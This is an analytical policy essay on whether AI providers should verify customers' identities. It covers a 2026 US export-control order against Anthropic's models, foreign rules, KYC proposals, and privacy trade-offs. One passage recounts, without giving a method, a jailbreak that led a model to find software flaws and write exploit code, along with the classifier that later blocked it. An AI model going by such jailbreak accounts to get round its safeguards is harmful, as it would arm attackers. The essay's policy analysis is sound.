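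In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train one of the biggest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government went much further with one company, Anthropic. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

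Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and without warning, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

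Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent.

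The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the exploit code.

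Anthropic had an interest in that result, although anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on the other models. The company also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The model's capabilities, rather than any customer's use of it, reportedly prompted the order. Commerce tried to keep foreign intelligence services out by excluding everyone who was not American.

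### Nationality as a test for customers

Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for all users and left its other models running. Under the export rules, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The term also covers organisations incorporated abroad.

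Anthropic's usual checks could not show whether the order covered a particular customer. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so knowing a customer's location did not help. Identity documents would not have settled it either, because many of the driving licences Anthropic accepts do not give a nationality, and the holder of a foreign passport may be a lawful US resident.

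Nationality is also a poor indicator of who works for a state. An American in Chicago could have done the same work for the same ministry as the hypothetical analyst in Lisbon without breaking the order's nationality rule.

The shutdown hurt cyber defenders. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

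The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that use AI to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of staff who use AI tools. American employers would have to design such controls carefully, because the laws that limit how they screen for North Korean workers also restrict discrimination by citizenship.

On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick about what it called a significant new use of export controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of those controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

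### A list of trusted organisations

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick partly replaced the nationality test with a list of approved organisations. In a June 26 letter, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved customers as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else remained cut off, and the letter did not change access to Fable 5.

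The list was workable because Anthropic needed to know only which organisation it was dealing with. Each organisation then had to control which of its staff used the model, and employers know their staff far better than an AI provider can. The list would not stop an employee of a listed organisation who secretly worked for a foreign government, but it made access much harder for outsiders. Anthropic could not easily extend this approach to the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had made Fable available.

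Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day in all of Anthropic's supported regions, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organisations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to show them its threat intelligence reports before publication, so officials may learn sooner about state-backed customers Anthropic has caught. None of these published commitments requires Anthropic to verify more customers.

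While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order. Anthropic's own access rules depend on location and ownership, so it would need this information mainly if a government restricted access by nationality again. To keep a model running after another order with 90 minutes' notice, Anthropic would need to have already checked its users' nationality, not just have permission to collect the data.

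### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

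The order was also based on the assumption that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether a company releases any technology when its model answers a prompt.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that export controls probably do not cover remote use of an AI model, because a user receives an answer but never sees the source code or the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The US Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown.

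Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code with great effort, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Anthropic's accusations suggest that labs have found distillation practical enough to repeat on a huge scale. Even if distillation amounts to release, it takes thousands or millions of exchanges, so it would be a better reason to control bulk use than to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

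Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company had used Fable 5 and said losing access had significantly affected its business. It argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from some controls. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may find the case moot without ruling on the main legal question.

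The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June 2026, would let the US Commerce Department control remote access to technologies that its export rules already cover. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that the department does not yet have this power. As the firm describes it, the bill would authorise controls but would not itself require providers to verify customers. If the department used the power to bar customers from particular countries, however, providers would need some way to identify them.

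### Government review and the first users of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to HSF Kramer, officials can study a model for up to 30 days, looking mainly at cyber capabilities and other security risks. The order states that it does not create a licensing or permit requirement. RUSI, a British security think tank, criticises the use of a classified threshold to decide which models the review covers in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Neither HSF Kramer nor RUSI describes any duty in the order to verify customers.

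Officials nevertheless influenced who could use GPT-5.6 first. At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to a small group of partners when it released the model on June 26. OpenAI said that it had told the government which partners were participating and that the limit was a short-term step. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as "government-approved". OpenAI was still choosing its customers if officials only received the names, but the government had a veto if their approval was required. Either arrangement would make it hard for an unknown state-backed customer to get access, but only while the group stayed small.

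The administration had still not published its framework for AI models by October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing and says it is unclear which models the framework covers. Without the text, outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework sets any conditions on customers.

### Duties in Europe and China

Of the measures in this table, only China's rules currently require AI providers to verify their users.

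| Measure | Status | Does it require companies to verify customers? |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Proposed, not enacted | Yes, foreign customers of cloud companies |
| California bill, 2024 | Vetoed | Yes, the largest customers of computing clusters |
| Commerce order to Anthropic | In force June 12 to 30, 2026 | Not explicitly, but it barred foreign nationals |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | No |
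| Remote Access Security Act | Pending in June 2026 | No, but it could lead to controls that need checks |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties arriving in stages | No |
| China's deep synthesis rules | In force since January 2023 | Yes |

US sanctions already forbid AI companies to serve certain customers, but they largely leave each company to decide how to find them.

The EU's AI Act focuses on models and the companies that make them. According to RUSI, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and can test the models itself or appoint independent experts to test them. A voluntary code of practice under the Act suggests limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, but does not require it. Britain has no general AI law. Its Online Safety Act requires some services to check users' ages, which they can do without learning who the users are.

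China's rules on "deep synthesis" cover software that generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify each user's identity, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a company's registration code. They may not let unverified users publish content on the service. A phone number can serve as proof because Chinese phone companies must check a customer's identity before issuing one. In April 2023 regulators included another real-name requirement in draft rules for generative AI. They dropped it from the final version, which took effect that August, but the deep synthesis rules still apply.

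These rules help the Chinese authorities trace people who use AI to produce forbidden content. They were not designed to reveal which users work for the state, and a police engineer has no need to hide a real name from the government when registering with DeepSeek. They also don't help Anthropic identify the people behind a relay service. The Chinese authorities can more easily identify those people, because many of them pay through WeChat or Alipay, which have already verified their identities.

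## Whether the law should require customer verification

China's real-name rules apply to everyone who uses a service. An early American plan for know-your-customer checks in AI would have covered only the very few customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model.

### Egan and Heim's plan for cloud companies

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how checks on the biggest AI customers could operate. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them over the internet. Microsoft had already called for customer checks in AI, and President Trump's 2021 order covered foreign cloud customers in general.

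Under Egan and Heim's plan, a cloud company would add up the calculations that each customer's rented chips performed. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could do this without looking at a customer's data or code. Any customer approaching a set total would have to prove its identity, and one that reached the total without doing so would lose access. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the total at the amount of computing that went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had needed by then.

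The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of each beneficial owner. It would also outline what it wanted the computing power for. The cloud company would report any customer that matched a government "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of its money was unclear. A new unit in the Commerce Department would enforce the scheme and could order a cloud company to stop serving a customer.

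Egan and Heim draw a lesson about enforcement from banking. For more than a decade, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

Egan and Heim also expected evasion. A customer could split one training run among several cloud companies or rent through a shell company. Cloud companies could catch split training runs by comparing their customer lists, using encryption that reveals only the entries the lists have in common. To catch shell companies, they counted partly on the new US register of company owners, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it.

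*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter, international version. Cloud companies would log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Penalties would range from fines to criminal prosecution.

### Few buyers, many users

Egan and Heim's plan leaves out the everyday use of finished models, which is how nearly all the state-backed customers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases got what they wanted.

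Somebody who rents enough chips to train a leading model spends tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiates with a sales team. The seller therefore already knows the customer, and a few days of extra checks add little to the cost. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold. Model users are harder to separate by how much they use, because a student and an intelligence officer may each ask 20 questions a day.

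The number of customers also limits how thorough a check can be. One investigator could spend two days on each of 50 large buyers in 100 days, but doing the same for 10 million users would take about 80,000 investigators a year. Checks on users therefore have to be quick and mostly automatic, and someone using a borrowed identity can pass them.

Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Training* that moving checks from training to use would mean handling a high volume of small requests, many of them sent by software, and that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run. A cloud company can use its billing records to apply Egan and Heim's threshold, but a model provider trying to detect work done for a state has to examine what people write.

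### Six designs for a law

A law on access to models could take at least six forms. The table shows a plausible version of each.

| Design | Whose identity somebody must check | What the company collects | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify everyone | Every account holder | A name and an identity document, perhaps with a selfie | A regulator that inspects providers |
| Verify for the most capable models or sensitive uses | Customers who ask for them | Identity, employer and intended use | A regulator that also decides which models and uses count |
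| Verify companies and heavy users | Businesses, and accounts above a set volume | Registration, owners and purpose | A regulator that audits a sample of files |
| Require resellers to verify | The resellers' customers | Identity, which the reseller keeps, and a code for each user | Providers through their contracts, with a regulator behind them |
| Require reports of suspected state use | Nobody | Evidence from the account's records | An agency that receives the reports |
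| Leave checks voluntary and protect sharing | Nobody | Technical signs of misuse | Nobody, though privacy and competition authorities set limits |

The designs can be combined. A law could require resellers to verify their customers, for instance, and also protect providers that share information.

Proposals to require checks on model users are less detailed than the plan for cloud companies. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, published in 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says policymakers can "encourage or mandate" know-your-customer practices at AI developers as well as cloud companies, but does not specify which customers the developers should check or what they should collect. Egan, on an ARI panel, recommended such checks to developers to protect their technology from theft.

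*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes dividing AI systems into three tiers. People could use educational systems anonymously, while research systems would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for approved purposes and with full records kept.

Ordinary subscribers already use models near the frontier, so a law like this would take something away from millions of people. Somebody would also have to keep updating its boundaries, because a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. RUSI asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. Lawmakers could answer those questions publicly, which would improve on each provider's private rules.

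Verifying customers for sensitive uses requires more than checking a passport. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers ask for government identification and review a statement of intended use, much as research institutions review potentially dangerous experiments. For cyber defenders, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds regular renewal of access and hardware security keys. The riskiest models might run only on secured terminals in controlled buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this voluntarily for cyber work, so a law could start by requiring every provider to do at least what they do now.

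A legal duty to check heavy users would come closest to Egan and Heim's plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of running customer checks on "users with high output needs". But customers can easily avoid a per-account threshold by spreading their use across several accounts. The average account in the Alibaba campaign sent about 850 exchanges a day at the peak, so a threshold of 1,000 would have missed it. The law would have to count linked accounts together.

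For business customers, lawmakers could borrow from a proposal on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters file a standard form with the Commerce Department confirming that they screened the buyer against the relevant lists, verified its owners and resolved any warning signs. An AI provider could file the same kind of form for a large customer and keep the identity documents in its own files unless an auditor asked for them.

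*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urges the Commerce Department to blacklist foreign resellers that lack adequate customer checks and that investigators have identified as routes for distillation. The blacklist might not stop American providers from answering a listed reseller's requests, so CNAS also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. CNAS adds that legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter hold information that would identify their customers but have no duty to share it.

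### Reporting and sharing without identity checks

A duty to report suspected state use would resemble banks' duty to file suspicious activity reports, but providers would not have to verify customers' identities when they open accounts. A report could contain the account's email address, network addresses and relevant conversations even if the provider did not know the user's real name. But to avoid penalties, providers might report anyone whose work looked vaguely official. The law would need to set a clear standard of suspicion and protect providers that make honest mistakes in their reports.

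CNAS prefers voluntary cooperation among American companies. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, confirm that providers may share technical signs of distillation. Providers could convert a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If two providers reported matching hashes, both would know that a campaign might be under way without disclosing the prompt. Social media companies already share hashes of terrorist material.

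CNAS also wants a government centre to publish voluntary best practices for verifying business customers, which would give smaller companies a standard to follow. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) likewise favours sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. She warned that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate customers.

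The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved 43–0 in April 2026, would create a voluntary channel between model owners and the Commerce Department. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that the bill leaves the competition and privacy problems unresolved. The paper proposes that officials first investigate which laws actually prevent sharing, then recommend any changes needed.

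All three focus on distillation, where providers have a commercial reason to cooperate. A provider gains less from exposing a police bureau that pays for an ordinary subscription. Legal protection for sharing findings would not give the provider a reason to look for such customers.

### Arguments for a mandate

A provider that demands a passport may lose customers to one that does not, as Anthropic lost a Beijing founder to OpenAI's Codex. Supporters of a mandate can first argue that requiring every provider to make the same checks would remove this disadvantage.

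Opponents can reply that a national law only moves the competition abroad. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the American cloud proposal to unsettle allies that already felt too dependent on American technology companies. Foreign governments would not want Washington to collect details of their companies' AI projects or order a cloud provider to cut those companies off. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. Such an agreement would reduce the incentive to switch countries, but it would take years to negotiate and China might not join.

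A second argument for a mandate is that a ban by one provider achieves little if the operator can open an account with another the same day. A mandate would make the operator pass an identity check at the second provider too, but the check would not reveal the ban. An operator banned by Anthropic could still pass OpenAI's check with the same passport.

To stop banned customers from signing up with another provider, the law would have to create a shared register of banned people or let providers compare identities. Either measure could spread one provider's mistakes to all the others.

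Identity checks also make repeat abuse more expensive. Replacing 3,500 banned accounts, roughly the number in use at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, would cost between 1.2 million and 8.4 million yuan at the prices reported for Claude accounts in Indonesians' names. If each person could hold only one account, replacing them would also require 3,500 different people. These obstacles could ruin a relay service that sells cheap access and would at least slow a distillation campaign, but they would hardly affect an intelligence officer who needs one account.

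The argument from cost therefore supports checks on resellers and heavy users better than checks on everyone.

### Arguments against, and the replies

The most direct objection to requiring verification is that state services can pass an identity check more easily than almost anyone else. They can issue genuine passports in false names, recruit people who live in supported countries and pay others to lend their identities. A mandate could stop amateurs but create a false belief that it had kept out professionals too.

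However, many state-backed customers are not professional deceivers. The Iranian propaganda staff told Claude where they worked, and the Chinese law enforcement user gave ChatGPT internal reports to edit. Customers like these might struggle with a document check, or make a traceable mistake while evading it. The objection is a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof of innocence, but a weaker reason to abandon checks.

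Another objection is that anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without an account, because its maker publishes the files needed to run it. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing the use of AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

However, the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The British government estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier, according to IAPS. That gap may matter a great deal to someone looking for unknown software flaws, but it matters little to someone summarising news about dissidents. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for checking everyone more than the case for checking customers who want advanced cyber capabilities.

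Restrictions can also push harmless users towards open models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and argues that unpredictable American controls give other countries another reason to choose open models. A mandate with clear, published rules would drive away fewer of these users than a sudden order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

### Leaks, misuse and the loss of anonymity

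Companies that collect identity documents become targets for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed through an outside contractor. Many had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million people from one Korean internet company, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year.

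A law could reduce the danger by requiring providers to delete documents soon after checking them. It could also let customers use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact, such as that they hold a valid passport, without revealing anything else. Some versions can give each person one fixed code per provider, which would limit duplicate accounts without disclosing the person's name.

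These methods still require somebody to check the original document. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (2025), which concerns finance, notes that the checking company may see everything on an identity document when the seller needs only part of it, and that a breach could expose it all. Privacy can also hinder investigators, because a provider that holds only a code cannot compare the customer's name with a sanctions list or tell the police who was behind an account.

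Governments can also misuse identity checks. A government that can demand the records could learn which citizens asked a model about tax evasion, abortion or its own officials. A government that decides who counts as trusted could reward its allies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. It recommends that Congress require public disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model. The same safeguards would suit a verification law, particularly if officials could add names to a list of people providers must refuse.

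Anonymity is valuable to people whom governments pursue. A journalist might use a model to translate a leaked document, and a dissident might use one to draft an appeal to foreign newspapers. If their accounts carry verified names, a single leak or court order could connect them to the work. The danger is greatest for exiles, since a security ministry may be looking for them.

A duty to verify every customer would take away the anonymity that a careful person can still get with a free account, a VPN and an email address that nobody connects to them. Supporters of verification can answer that few customers are anonymous now, because a payment card usually leads to a name and people reveal a great deal in conversation. Anonymous access to ordinary models, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* allows for its lowest tier, would preserve most of what a translator or letter-writer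 needs, but it would also leave the same access to the people tracking them.

Some people have no documents that a provider would accept. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official identification. Others have an expired card, a document from a country the provider does not support, or no phone with a camera. A law could let a school, employer or refugee agency vouch for them, although an intelligence service could set up or infiltrate such an organisation. Requiring verification only for a few sensitive uses would preserve access for far more of these people than accepting alternative documents would.

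### The comparison with age checks

Lawmakers have moved faster on age checks for chatbot users. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026) reports that California has extended its age-check laws to chatbots.

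Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have objected that the GUARD Act would make adults hand over documents or face scans before they could use a chatbot. They argue that this would discourage people from asking about sensitive subjects and create new stores of personal data. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) adds that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the data risk. The European Union's age-check app shows a website only that the user is old enough, but people must first set up the app with government identification or something similar.

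These objections apply more strongly to checks for state-backed customers. An age check has to establish only one fact, and the company can then forget who the person is. To recognise a banned operator who returns, the company must keep a record of their identity, or at least a lasting code, and monitor what they do. A state can also issue its operators new passports, an option not open to a 14-year-old who borrows a parent's licence to pass an age check.

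Age checks could make a wider identity mandate cheaper, because providers would already have the software and contracts. They would also make it tempting to reuse data that people gave for another purpose. A law that requires age checks should therefore forbid providers from keeping documents collected for those checks for use in other investigations, unless lawmakers openly decide to create an identity mandate too.

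### The designs in an invented market

An invented market makes the trade-off between these designs easier to see. Suppose that AI providers have 10 million customers and that 500 state-backed actors use their models. Of these actors, 100 rely on stolen keys or illicit relays, so they are not customers at all. The other 400 are spread among four groups:

- 9.4 million ordinary customers, including 250 actors
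- 200,000 customers who want the most capable models or sensitive functions, including 20 actors
- 300,000 companies and heavy users, including 80 actors
- 100,000 customers of authorised resellers, including 50 actors

Suppose also that 40 percent of the actors, like the invented Lisbon analyst, can pass an identity check in their own names. The other 60 percent would have to find another method, such as borrowing an identity or moving to an open-weight model.

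| Who faces a check | Customers checked | Actors among them | Actors who must change method | Customers checked per actor who must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 million | 400 | 240 | About 42,000 |
| Users of capable models or sensitive functions | 200,000 | 20 | 12 | About 17,000 |
| Companies and heavy users | 300,000 | 80 | 48 | About 6,300 |
| Resellers' customers | 100,000 | 50 | 30 | About 3,300 |
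| All three targeted groups | 600,000 | 150 | 90 | About 6,700 |

Checking everyone affects the most actors. Compared with checking the three targeted groups, it forces another 150 actors to change method, but it also requires checks on another 9.4 million customers, or about 63,000 for each additional actor. Checks on capable models also involve many customers for each actor affected, but they may be more useful than the table suggests if those 12 actors are planning serious cyberattacks.

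The ranking depends on how the actors are distributed among customers, which no provider publishes. The example assumes that they are more common among heavy users and resellers' customers than in the general public. If they were spread evenly, targeted checks would lose their advantage. The ranking also depends on how many actors can pass the checks. If state services helped 90 percent of them pass, checking all 10 million customers would make only 40 actors change method.

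Some of the 240 would continue by moving to the relays that the first 100 already use. A universal check would also make it harder for relays to obtain accounts, which the example leaves out.

Neither a duty to report nor protection for sharing information would require any of the 10 million customers to provide documents. To match the three targeted checks, providers would have to identify 90 of the 500 actors from their behaviour. If 78 percent of the providers' final flags were right, as in the earlier example of two independent checks, they would also wrongly flag about 25 customers. That is far fewer than the 600,000 who would face a targeted check, but each of the 25 could lose an account or be investigated, while most of the 600,000 would lose a few minutes and some privacy.
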